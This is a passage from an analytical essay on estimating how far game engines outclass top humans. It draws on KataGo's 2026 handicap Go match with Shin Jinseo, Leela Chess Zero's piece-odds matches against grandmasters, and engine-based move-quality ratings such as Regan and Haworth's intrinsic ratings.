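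The comparison with Fine Art is less clear-cut. Fine Art's opponents won 12 per cent of their games in January 2018. If Shin had had the same chance in each game, he would have won at least two of three about once in 26 attempts, which is unlikely but possible. If the two sets of games are treated as equivalent, they can be combined, giving the professionals 6 wins in 37, or 16 per cent. Arguing for a much higher figure requires reasons to think that Shin's games were different.

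### Why Shin may have done better

The most obvious difference is the human player, since Fine Art played its 34 games against a range of professionals. Morse told Lantz that Shin is the strongest human player in history and dominates Go more than Magnus Carlsen dominates chess. But Morse also estimates that Fine Art's win rate at two stones falls only slightly against the very best professionals. Unless Shin is far stronger than even those players, his strength explains only part of the result.

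Thinking time probably mattered more, mainly because Shin could choose how to spend it. The second game lasted about 290 minutes. 羊城晚报 reports 299 moves, so KataGo made about 149 of them and used at most 50 minutes. Shin therefore averaged a little over a minute and a half per move, not much more than the minute that Fine Art's opponents get. But he could play the memorised opening quickly and spend much longer on dangerous fights, where an engine gains most, which a professional limited to one minute per move cannot do.

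Shin could also prepare for his opponent. KataGo is open source, and South Korean professionals train with it more than with any other program. He could find out which openings it played and how it answered his, and he could practise keeping an 18-point lead against it as often as he liked. The flying knife in the second game shows that this preparation was useful. Professionals who challenged Fine Art could study its published games but could not run the program at home.

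The money gave him a reason to do this work. It may also explain why he played so cautiously once he was ahead, whereas someone in a casual online game might have tried something more interesting.

Shin did not exploit the flaw that Wang and colleagues had found, which involved groups that surround one another. Morse said that Shin's wins had nothing to do with such tricks, and that KataGo's developers had since trained it on the positions that caused the most obvious failures.

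KataGo's settings are the hardest explanation to assess. Morse believed that the handicap mode was off. In that case, KataGo calculated from the position that it was about 18 points behind, but chose its moves as if Shin were as strong as itself, so it gave little weight to the chance that a human would answer wrongly. Morse thought that the handicap mode would have made the fighting in the second game harder for Shin and could have won it for KataGo. He talked with Wu during the match, so he may have been well informed, but the organisers do not appear to have published the settings. The rare approach in the first game also suggests that the mode was on, because Morse considered that move extremely unlikely without it.

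The ban on calculating during Shin's turns was probably a smaller disadvantage. KataGo lost several hours of calculation per game, although much of that time would have gone into replies that Shin never played. According to Morse, people who ran KataGo at home with much longer searches found different moves in some positions of the second game. This suggests more calculation would have helped at least a little.

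Given these differences, Shin could plausibly have done much better than Fine Art's opponents without being very lucky. The two records suggest that a typical professional needs nearly three stones in a fast game, while the best player in the world needs about two when he has hours to think and has prepared for the program. The second estimate is much less certain, and it applies to KataGo as set up in July 2026.

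### The 11.5-point win

In the last game, Shin started 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained only 7 points on him in 221 moves. Moving first is worth about that much. Morse observed that these numbers imply Shin could have kept the game close as Black with no komi, but he called the idea "absolutely absurd" and did not believe it.

Even if the arithmetic is right, Shin would have lost an even game with a fair komi by 7 points. Strong engines can turn a lead of a point or two into a nearly certain win, so a 7-point loss would still have been a clear defeat.

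It was also his best game of the three. KataGo gained 14 points in the second and more than 18.5 in the first, which Shin resigned. The median is 14 points, or about one stone. Even with exact margins for all three games, their average would be uncertain by about 9 points in either direction if the standard deviation is 8 points per game, and by about 15 if it is 13.

More importantly, the head start changed how Shin could play. He could avoid almost every fight and accept small losses in return for a simpler board. 羊城晚报 points out that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, the human has to assume that it has already worked out what follows. A player who is 18 points ahead can back away and still win, but in an even game, backing away repeatedly means losing slowly, and the alternative is to fight, as Shin did in the game he lost. KataGo gained the 7 points when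 Shin could choose a quiet game, and it might have gained far more in an even one.

On the other hand, slack play by the human can make the engine's advantage look larger than it is. According to Morse, Shin deliberately gave up many of the points he lost in the third game to simplify the position. He could have tried to keep them if he had needed them, so the 7 points partly reflect caution rather than error. AlphaGo's slack play had the opposite effect and made its advantage look smaller. It is hard to know how large either effect was without a series of games at smaller handicaps.

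KataGo's play may have contributed to the unusual margin. Morse said that professionals who beat Fine Art at two stones usually win by half a point or a point and a half, and that he had never heard of anyone winning by 11.5. He suspected that KataGo was less aggressive than it should have been in a handicap game. A more aggressive KataGo might have won, or it might have taken bigger risks and lost by even more. The margin would then have been even less useful for predicting the result of an even game.

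The sponsors want to hold a match every year. Morse had heard that in 2027 KataGo might be allowed to use its handicap mode and as much thinking time as Shin, with the handicap still at two stones. If Shin won again, he might get no stones in the following match, only a game without komi, and KataGo's settings might be turned back down. This would make for good contests, but a change in the result from one year to the next could come from the settings, the handicap, a newer KataGo or luck.

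One could measure Shin's break-even handicap by keeping the settings fixed and moving the komi a few points after every game, down when he wins and up when he loses. With a standard deviation of 13 points per game, 30 games would locate the handicap to within about 6 points either way, which is less than half a stone. Three games can locate it only to within about 18 points, which is as much as the head start Shin received.

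## What do material odds in chess reveal about the gap?

Chess has no winning margin and no komi to adjust, so material odds are its nearest equivalent of handicap stones. The break-even handicap is then a piece or combination of pieces instead of a number of stones.

A side that starts a knight down is objectively lost, so it can win or draw only if the opponent makes mistakes. The opponent also has the simple plan of exchanging pieces, which works because, as the grandmaster and chess programmer Larry Kaufman pointed out, it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4.

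Material is an imprecise unit for measuring the gap because pieces can't be divided and have no agreed value at the start of a game. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) valued a queen at 9, a rook at 4.6 and a knight at 3. A year later, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman preferred 8, 4 and 3, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, which makes a rook worth only one such pawn more than a knight.

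### Komodo and the knight

Komodo, an engine that Kaufman helped develop, played many of the early odds matches. In one of them, in January 2016, it beat the Israeli grandmaster Victor Mikhalevski 5–1, according to *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski*. A few days later it played four games with different handicaps against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) reports that Komodo drew the first game after giving up a pawn and the first move, a handicap it evaluated at 1.5 pawns.

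In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, which started each game without a knight. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. About three quarters of the predictions before the match, including many by grandmasters, favoured Komodo, but Smerdon won 5–1, as Doggers reported in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*. Kaufman concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at that speed.

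Experts then erred in the other direction. In *In ten years Stockfish or Komodo will beat Nakamura with Knight Odds* (2021), a forum discussion, Kaufman found it hard to imagine Komodo ever coming out ahead at knight odds in rapid chess, where each side has roughly 10 to 60 minutes. Another participant argued that the engine's strength would soon stop mattering, because Nakamura could force exchanges whatever the engine played, and that a stronger engine might even do worse because it would see its troubles further ahead.

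### Playing for mistakes

That last remark turned out to be partly right. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a piece down, its deep search refutes every trap it could set, so setting one appears to gain nothing. Between 2023 and 2025, the developers of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) changed this assumption in several ways.

Leela Chess Zero's developers started with contempt, a setting that makes the engine's search account for the difference in strength between the players. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the user enters the players' ratings, which the engine uses to adjust its predicted chances of a win, draw or loss. A position that is bad against an equal can then look promising against a weaker player. The first public odds program, LeelaKnightOdds, appeared on the chess website Lichess in November 2023. It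 was set to ratings of 2800 for the human and 3300 for Leela, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023).

With contempt, Leela plays moves that are objectively worse but keep the game complicated. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, described it sacrificing a couple of pawns on top of the missing knight to create winning chances. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange. An opponent of its own strength would probably punish the retreat, but humans often don't.

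The developers next trained networks for odds games. Ordinary networks had seen few positions with pieces missing from the start and played especially badly without a bishop, as if it were still on the board. For the new training games, a Leela network started a piece down against a network that imitated human play. The two never switched colours. In the discussion that Kaufman started, developer Kolby Mcgowan explained that this teaches the network odds play for one side and human play for the other, which helps the search find moves that humans are likely to miss. Training began from an existing strong network and used between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

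Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed the search itself. The program searches as usual in positions where it is to move. In each position where the opponent is to move, it searches as usual for a fixed number of visits, then freezes the proportions in which it has examined the replies. From then on it picks replies at random in those proportions, even if one of them turns out to be a blunder. The simulated opponent can therefore still make mistakes while the program keeps looking deeper for its own best moves.

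Suppose a program can set a trap to which its human opponent has two replies. The program has a 90 per cent chance of winning after the natural reply, but only a 5 per cent chance after the other, which is harder to find. An ordinary search soon gives nearly all its visits to the harder reply and values the trap at about 5 per cent, so the program would choose a quiet move valued at 10 per cent instead. If search contempt freezes the proportions of visits when 70 per cent have gone to the natural reply, the search values the trap at 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 5, or 64.5 per cent, so the program sets the trap.

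### Stronger in one sense, weaker in another

Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The table gives the program's winning percentage.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More search makes an engine stronger in ordinary chess, but here the ordinary search did worse with 20,000 positions than with 800. The extra calculation made the engine play more like a normal top engine, which is the wrong way to play without a queen. With search contempt, the results kept improving. If we treat the percentages as scores, search contempt was about 450 Elo points ahead of ordinary search at 20,000 positions. The gain against humans was smaller, about 150 points for the programs on Lichess.

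The odds-trained network had already made a difference of similar size. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that it won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 of its 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at 15+10. The best previous result against grandmasters under these conditions was Komodo Dragon's combined 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. These scores put Leela 280 Elo points above its opponent after giving the knight, and Komodo 120 points below. The opponents differed and the samples are small, but a 400-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

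The engines' ordinary results did not predict such a jump. But draws may have hidden part of the difference between the engines, so the Komodo comparison alone would not prove that the training caused the jump. Joshi's test is more convincing because changing only the search raised the score at queen odds from 25 to 82 per cent.

This kind of training weakens play in ordinary chess. Joshi found that when both sides assume a weak opponent, they make objectively bad moves more often, and more of their games end in a win or a loss. This hardly matters against humans. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, was fairly sure that the knight-odds network would also win every even game against any human, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands.

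### The matches of 2024 to 2026

The table lists the main results against grandmasters. The last column converts each score into an Elo gap, which is positive if Leela was still stronger after giving the handicap.

| Opponent and date | Handicap | Time limit | Leela's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | 3 of 10 | −147 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15 of 18 | +280 |
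| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Classical | 3.5 of 8 | −44 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5 of 9 | +492 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 14 of 16 | +338 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, June 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 | +130 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 | −62 |

Navara faced a version of Leela that relied on contempt alone. Like Shin Jinseo before the 2026 Go match, he prepared thoroughly. Sadler reports that Navara played through more than 250 of Leela's games by hand and set himself rules such as exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet. After winning the first two games, Navara shortened the time limit to give the program a better chance.

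Nakamura, by contrast, planned to play only three games, talked to his audience throughout and had done little to prepare an opening. He won the first game but later lost ten in a row. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes his comment on the experience, "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." He still did better than other leading players. Members of the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

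In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) reports that a rook made less of a difference than expected. Leela's lead fell by about 210 Elo points from knight odds to rook odds, and some of that drop came from colour, because Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 rook-odds games. The developers estimate that having White is worth about 100 points in odds chess, or about 57 points averaged over the match. That leaves about 150 points for the difference between a rook and a knight. Leela had also moved to a faster graphics card, and with two matches this short, the measured change could easily be off by 200 points.

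By 2026 Kaufman was offering prizes for beating Leela at larger handicaps. In the first challenge, Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, most of them at three minutes per side with no added time. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won by 20–14.

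Leela's performance rating was more than 100 points lower with an extra second per move. Beating it took over 70 moves on average, so the extra time added more than a minute to the original three. Many of the players had also gained experience at the faster speed by then, which makes the effect of the extra time hard to isolate. In the second challenge, which opened on 21 March, Leela played without either knight, and games went back to three minutes without added time.

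### What time is worth

*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum discussion, gives the results for both Benjamin and Caruana. Benjamin won his match 4.5–3.5 on 27 January 2025, playing at a classical time limit with hours per game. Caruana was second in the world rankings and much stronger than Benjamin, but he scored half a point in nine games the next day, with three minutes plus two seconds per move.

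Benjamin's result may also have depended on the settings. He won the first two games, and after the third the developers raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, which increased its usual thinking time from about one second to one and a half. Leela had a positive score over the remaining five games, though Kaufman acknowledged that this could be a coincidence.

*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published by Leela Chess Zero in December 2025, provides a larger comparison. On 29 November, Leela played members of a Jerusalem club, starting each game without one of its rooks. The club players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Kaufman's team compared the results with Leela's blitz games at rook odds against players in the world's top 50.

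| | Blitz, mostly 3+2 | Classical, 90+30 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average rating | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Leela's score | 44.5 of 59 (75.4%) | 22 of 31 (71.0%) |
| Elo gap implied by the score | +195 | +155 |
| Performance rating | 2909 | 2321 |

Leela gave the same handicap and moved quickly in both cases, but the two performance ratings differ by 588 points. The extra time made the humans play as if they were that much stronger.

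Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 450 to 730 points. The true effect may lie in the lower half, because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Leela's rating against the titled players was also higher, at 2417, which would cut the gap to about 490. One reason for the higher rating is that Leela readily repeats moves for a draw when it is behind. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

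Kaufman had estimated, while discussing Nakamura's match, that tripling a player's time is worth roughly 200 points. In a 60-move game, 3+2 gives each player 5 minutes and 90+30 gives 120, or 24 times as much. That is just under three triplings, so his estimate implies a gap of about 580 points. But the 2023 guide to contempt suggested only 50 points per doubling, which implies about 230. The usual estimate for the gap between blitz and classical play without odds is around 500 points.

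According to the Jerusalem report, a human needs to be close to International Master strength, a FIDE rating of about 2400, to break even with Leela in blitz when it starts without its queen. In classical chess, a player of that level breaks even when Leela starts without a rook. The extra time is therefore worth about the difference between a queen and a rook to the human.

The report puts the break-even rating for knight odds in classical chess at about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. Cutting the time to 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move adds about 100 points to the rating a human needs at knight or rook odds. The knight-odds estimate has less support, because the tournament included only two such games, both won by Leela, while the rook-odds estimate rests on 31 games.

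Because time matters so much, organisers can adjust the clock when they can't adjust the material. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* observed in early 2024 that anyone strong enough to beat Leela at knight odds in a slow game must have a "fair time control" at which the match would be even. Finding that time control would locate the break-even point more precisely than switching from a knight to a rook. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura's fair time control at knight odds would be about 10+5. Someone replied that tripling the time would then have to add 338 points, and Kaufman agreed that 200 was more likely. Kaufman also thought Nakamura might have scored 3–13 if he had not resigned some games early, which would reduce the deficit to about 255 points.

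The developers' own figures imply different rates for converting missing material into Elo points. In early 2024 they rated Leela's rapid play on Lichess at 2800 with knight odds and 1800 with queen odds. The two odds differ by about six pawns' worth of material, which gives about 170 points per pawn. In December 2024, with the new network, they estimated 70 points per pawn. Comparing queen odds in blitz with rook odds in classical chess, using Kaufman's piece values, suggests about 150.

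### Who receives the piece

An extra knight can help one opponent far more than another. In the 2021 discussion, a participant gave the first version of Komodo an extra knight against Stockfish 12, a much stronger engine, and Komodo won. The participant also had Komodo Dragon give odds to much older engines, and its best result was a draw against Mephisto Dallas, a chess computer from the 1980s. Old engines are weak strategists, but time pressure doesn't make them lose pieces to simple tactics. These were only a few games, and the engines giving odds had no special training for it. Kaufman thinks the odds programs would also do better than normal engines against traditional ones, though the improvement would be smaller than against human-like opponents.

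Human players also don't necessarily keep their usual order. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, an amateur named Pablo Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, played 14 games under the same time limit and scored 2.5 points from five draws. In several of them he locked the pawns and moved his king back and forth until the position repeated, a method that avoided losing but would not have won him a match. He had White in 11 games, compared with Nakamura's eight. The two scores correspond to a lead for Nakamura of only about 135 Elo points, far less than the real difference in their playing strength.

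Reports of a break-even handicap should therefore state the opponent, the time limit and what the program was trained to do. Once these are specified, developers can measure the handicap more cheaply than by paying grandmasters. Kaufman found that a network trained to imitate humans benefits from odds about as much as a person who plays equally well without them, so thousands of games against such networks could supply a first estimate. Developers would still have to check that estimate in games against people, because a person can prepare for a particular program and change plans after each loss.

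Any handicap a program has successfully given is also only a lower bound on what another could give under the same conditions. In 2020 a knight seemed too much to give a grandmaster in rapid chess, but four years later a network trained to play at odds gave Lenderman a knight and won easily. Nobody knows how many stones KataGo could give Shin Jinseo if it trained against opponents that make human mistakes instead of against weakened copies of itself.

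## How can an engine rate players by the quality of their moves?

A handicap match needs both players, and AlphaGo played its last public match in 2017. But its game records still exist, and a reference engine can measure how much each move lost. This gives dozens of measurements per game instead of a single result, and a player gets no credit for an opponent's blunder.

### The average loss per move

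Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, used this method to compare fourteen world champions, many of whom never met. They took 1,397 games from title matches, starting with the first in 1886. The engine Crafty searched each position to a depth of 12 plies, where a ply is one move by one side. For each champion they then calculated

average error = Σ |value of best move − value of move played| / number of moves

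with the values in pawns. They started at move 12, because opening theory has advanced so much that an earlier start would have favoured recent champions.

In an early attempt to deal with slack moves, Guid and Bratko also left out every move for which the best option and the move played both had evaluations more than two pawns from equality. A player with a decisive lead often chooses a safe move that is good enough to win, and a player in a lost position may gamble. Guid and Bratko thought it wrong to penalise either choice.

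José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest average error, 0.101 pawns per move, followed by Vladimir Kramnik with 0.106. Garry Kasparov had 0.129, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, came last with 0.230. These figures measure the distance from Crafty's choices. Guid and Bratko warned in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* against concluding that Crafty would gain a pawn on Kasparov every eight moves.

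Capablanca was known for keeping his games simple, and it is easier to avoid errors in simple positions. To correct for this, Guid and Bratko measured how complex each position was. Crafty searched it to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Each time a deeper search changed the best move, they added the difference in value between the new best move and the second-best one to the position's complexity score. A position scored high if a shallow search would have picked a much worse move than a deep one. The champions' errors increased with this score. On the same mix of positions, Kramnik's expected error was 0.105 and Capablanca's was 0.111, which reversed their original order.

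Even one player's average varies between matches. *Computers choose* (Guid and Bratko, 2006) reports that Kramnik's average was 0.090 against Kasparov in 2000 and 0.122 against Veselin Topalov in 2006.

To check Crafty, they compared the difference between the two players' average errors in each game with the result, and found a correlation of 0.89. Much of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If a game starts level, one side ends up winning, and the evaluations are consistent, the loser must have given away more than the winner. The correlation shows that Crafty could follow the course of a game, but it is weak evidence that average error measures anything the result does not.

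### The moves a player could have chosen

Guid and Bratko's average treats finding the only good move among thirty the same as choosing one of five equally good moves, although the first is harder. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) had the engine evaluate up to 50 moves in each position and estimated how likely a player of a given strength was to choose each one.

Their model starts with the loss δ of each move compared with the best, and turns it into a number y between 0 and 1:

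y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

The best move has δ = 0 and y = 1. The parameter s, which Regan and Haworth call sensitivity, sets how small a loss a player can notice, so a player with a small s can distinguish moves of nearly equal value. The parameter c, or consistency, controls how sharply y falls for larger losses, so a player with a high c rarely makes serious mistakes.

The model then converts these numbers into probabilities. If p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move, the probability of move i is

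pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

and p₀ takes the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Five equally good moves all have y = 1, so each gets a probability of 20 per cent if every other move is hopeless. Regan and Haworth also tried simply dividing each y by the sum of all of them, but this fitted real games less well.

Suppose a position offers three moves with losses of 0, 0.10 and 0.50. A player rated 2700 has s = 0.080 and c = 0.513. For the second move, (0.10/0.080)^0.513 is 1.12, so y is exp(−1.12), or 0.33, and 1/y is 3.07. For the third, 1/y is 12.9. The probability of the best move must therefore satisfy

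p₀ + p₀^3.07 + p₀^12.9 = 1

which gives p₀ = 0.68. The table compares this player with one rated 2200, who has s = 0.120 and c = 0.478.

| Loss | Chosen by a 2700 player | Chosen by a 2200 player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 32% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 4% |

The two players find the best move almost equally often, although the Elo formula predicts that the stronger one would score about 95 per cent against the weaker. The main difference is that the weaker player makes the half-pawn mistake about five times as often. This accounts for roughly nine tenths of the gap between their expected losses, which are 0.035 for the stronger player and 0.052 for the weaker. Since such mistakes are rare even for the weaker player, a grader needs hundreds of moves to tell the two apart.

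### Errors by a player who is ahead

The losses in this example are not measured in ordinary pawns. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that players who were 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead made errors almost twice as large as players in nearly level positions, and players who were behind by the same amount made errors more than twice as large. An advantage of half a pawn is far from decisive, so deliberate slack play can't explain much of this. Regan and colleagues thought it would be strange to conclude that strong masters play only half as well when slightly ahead, so they inferred that people judge differences between moves in proportion to the advantage one side already has.

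The model therefore gives less weight to a loss that occurs far from equality. It divides each small change in the evaluation by 1 + |v|, where v is the evaluation in pawns at that point. If the best move has the value v₀ and another has the value v₁, and both favour the same side, the scaled loss is

δ = |ln(1 + |v₀|) − ln(1 + |v₁|)|

In the model, losing half a pawn counts as 0.41 when the evaluation falls from +0.5 to 0, but only 0.13 when it falls from +3 to +2.5. Regan and Haworth left out positions in which either side was more than three pawns ahead.

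### Fitting the model to rated players

Regan and Haworth collected tournament games in which both players had ratings close to the same hundred-point mark, usually within 10 points. The games came from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009, but only the last period had enough games for every mark from 1600 to 2700. Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of its time, analysed more than 6,000 games to a reported depth of 13 plies, which took a processor core six to eight hours per game. After Regan and Haworth removed the first eight moves of every game and any repeated positions, each group had between about 5,000 and 25,000 moves.

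They then looked for the s and c that best described each group. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, gave values that badly misstated how often players found the best move, so they instead arranged the moves in each position from best to worst on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, giving each move a share equal to its predicted probability. If the model is right, the moves people played should fall within the first 30 per cent of the scale 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

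The table gives some of the results for 2006–2009, with the average error in scaled pawns. The last column is the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR), a rating on the Elo scale that Regan and colleagues calculated from s and c.

| Players' Elo rating | s | c | Moves matching Rybka's first choice | Average error | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 0.089 | 0.506 | 54.2% | 0.064 | 2589 |
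| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 2435 |
| 2200 | 0.120 | 0.478 | 48.3% | 0.092 | 2192 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 1922 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 45.4% | 0.122 | 1801 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 1565 |

Between ratings of 1600 and 2700, the share of moves that match Rybka's first choice rises by only 13 percentage points, while the average error falls by more than half, so counting matches is a poor way to rate players. The relation between rating and move quality stayed stable over time. Players rated 2600 had a fitted s of 0.087 in the two earlier periods and 0.089 in the last.

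### From moves to an Elo rating

To rate a player, Regan and colleagues first fit s and c to that player's moves. They then apply these values to a fixed set of positions, taken from world championship games of 2005 to 2007, and calculate the average error that the model predicts there. The rating is

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error

Players rated 2700 have a predicted error of 0.0572 pawns per move on the fixed set, which gives an IPR of about 2690. Each extra hundredth of a pawn of error per move lowers the IPR by 154 points. The fixed set is necessary because players face positions of different difficulty. In *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas criticised Guid and Bratko's basic method because it compares players' errors on different sets of positions.

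The formula does not use results or official ratings, so it also works for games played before the Elo system existed. Regan and colleagues give Capablanca's moves at the New York tournament of 1927 an IPR of 2936, which they note is not a typo, compared with 2580 for the tournament as a whole.

A better test is how well the formula predicts the ratings of players whose games were not used to fit it. Regan and Biswas ran this test on the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012. The IPRs averaged 2739, and the players' official ratings averaged 2741. The agreement is impressive because most of the games used for fitting came from weaker players.

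Individual ratings are much less exact. Kasparov had an official rating of 2805 when he beat Nigel Short in 1993, but his moves gave an IPR of 2639. Viswanathan Anand's moves in the 2012 match gave 2987, almost 200 points above his official rating. That figure comes from only 249 moves, and its 95 per cent range is 2795 to 3180.

The rating also depends on the method used. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, put Bobby Fischer's IPR in the 1972 match at 2650. Regan and Biswas later changed how they fitted the parameters and treated repetitions, and recalculated the formula as IPR = 3475 − 13896 × average error. The same 680 moves then gave an IPR of 2751.

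### How much information is there in a move?

Regan gave sample size as one reason for grading moves, since a professional who plays 50 games in a year makes about 1,500 important decisions. But a single move gives much less information about strength than a result does. The estimate of Fischer's rating from his moves in 20 games in 1972 had a range of about 170 points either way. If two equal players draw half their games, 20 results give the rating gap between them to within about 110 points either way. Results can therefore be at least as precise as move quality for a close match.

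Grading moves is more useful when one side always wins. Master's 60 straight wins put no upper limit on its lead, but the games contain thousands of moves, and an engine can still measure how large and frequent the professionals' errors were. However, one-sided games also distort this measurement.

Regan and colleagues analysed 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open. The strongest players' IPRs were higher than their Canadian ratings when all their games were included, but lower when only games between players with international ratings of 2400 or more were included. Weaker opponents probably pose easier problems, and fitting the model to each position did not fully correct for this. A program that outclasses all its opponents could get an inflated rating for the same reason.

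The type of game can have an even larger effect. Regan divided the long match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov that began in 1984 into three parts. The players' combined IPR was 2588 in games 1 to 9, 3002 in games 10 to 29 and 2771 in the rest. All but one of the games in the middle part were draws. The IPR probably rose there because cautious games gave the players fewer chances to go wrong and the model did not fully account for this. It is hard to believe that both players improved by 400 points within weeks and then lost most of the gain.

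Regan and colleagues also acknowledged that the model measures how well players handle the problems they face, but not how hard they make the game for their opponents. A reference engine would therefore underrate the versions of Leela Chess Zero trained for odds games, because their average error would rise as their results against people improved. Move quality measures how close a player comes to the engine's best play, which usually but not always goes along with winning.

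### Expected points and backgammon

Ismail (2023) measures the quality of a move by how many expected points it loses, instead of pawns, with a win worth 1 and a draw one half. If White's advantage falls from nine pawns to six, the loss is large when measured in pawns but almost zero in expected points, because White will win in either case.

Ismail combined these losses with the result of each game to give every player a score, and applied the method to more than a billion chess moves. Magnus Carlsen came first among players in world championship games, and Stockfish came first in games between engines. Comparing their scores directly to calculate the gap between them would be risky, because Carlsen played people and Stockfish played engines, and the Canadian games suggest that the opposition can affect such measures considerably.

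Backgammon players have long used a similar grade. Dice decide many games, so players compare error rates, which measure the expected winnings a player gives up per decision, as estimated by a strong program. Slack moves are less of a problem in backgammon because a player who is winning easily can still double or triple the stake with a big enough win.

### Points and win probability in Go

KataGo can grade a move by the points or the win probability it loses, while engines trained only on wins and losses provide just the win probability.

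Facebook's ELF OpenGo provides only win probabilities. In 2019 its developers published its evaluations of about 87,000 professional games, some from the 18th century. The engine was trained with a komi of 7.5 points, but Black gave no komi in the older games. A player who led by 3 points as Black in one of those games was winning and had good reason to play safely. The engine would evaluate the position as if that player were 4.5 points behind, and would count safe moves as errors because they gave up the chance to catch up. An engine can grade a player's decisions fairly only if its evaluations are based on what the player needed in order to win.

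Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They compared the win probability after each human move with that after the move an engine would have chosen. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

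Some of this improvement may come from memorising openings that engines recommend, which doesn't necessarily help a player judge unfamiliar positions. But if professionals did improve overall, AlphaGo was further ahead of the professionals of 2016 than it would be of today's.

KataGo lost two games to Shin Jinseo but gained 14 and 7 points during them, which gives a rough idea of the scale in points. Shin lost about 0.09 and 0.06 points per move more than KataGo did, and he gave up some of those points deliberately.

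### Why neither unit works for a whole game

AlphaGo ignored the margin, which causes a different problem for each unit. Suppose the change in the lead over the rest of a game has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the leader makes a move that loses 2 points. The table shows how much the move lowers the leader's chance of winning, calculated with Φ(μ/σ) from above.

| Lead before the move | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after | Loss in percentage points |
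|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 57.9% | 42.1% | 15.9 |
| 5 points | 84.1% | 72.6% | 11.6 |
| 10 points | 97.7% | 94.5% | 3.2 |
| 20 points | 99.997% | 99.984% | 0.01 |

The error is the same number of points in every row. Its effect on win probability is negligible in the last row, but so is the effect of the opponent's mistakes at that stage. If the side that is 20 points behind loses 2 more through a mistake, its chance of winning falls by only 0.003 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish a professional from a beginner.

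Adding up lost points over a whole game gives only the final margin, and adding up lost win probability gives only the result. The winner of an even game starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning and finishes at 100. If the engine's estimates are consistent, the loser's total losses therefore exceed the winner's by exactly 50 percentage points, whether the winner was slightly or vastly stronger.

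The speed at which the lead grew is more informative. A player who reaches a 95 per cent chance of winning by move 60 has probably outplayed the opponent by more than a player who gets there at move 200. A good measure therefore has to concentrate on the moves played while the result was still in doubt.

### Leaving out decided positions

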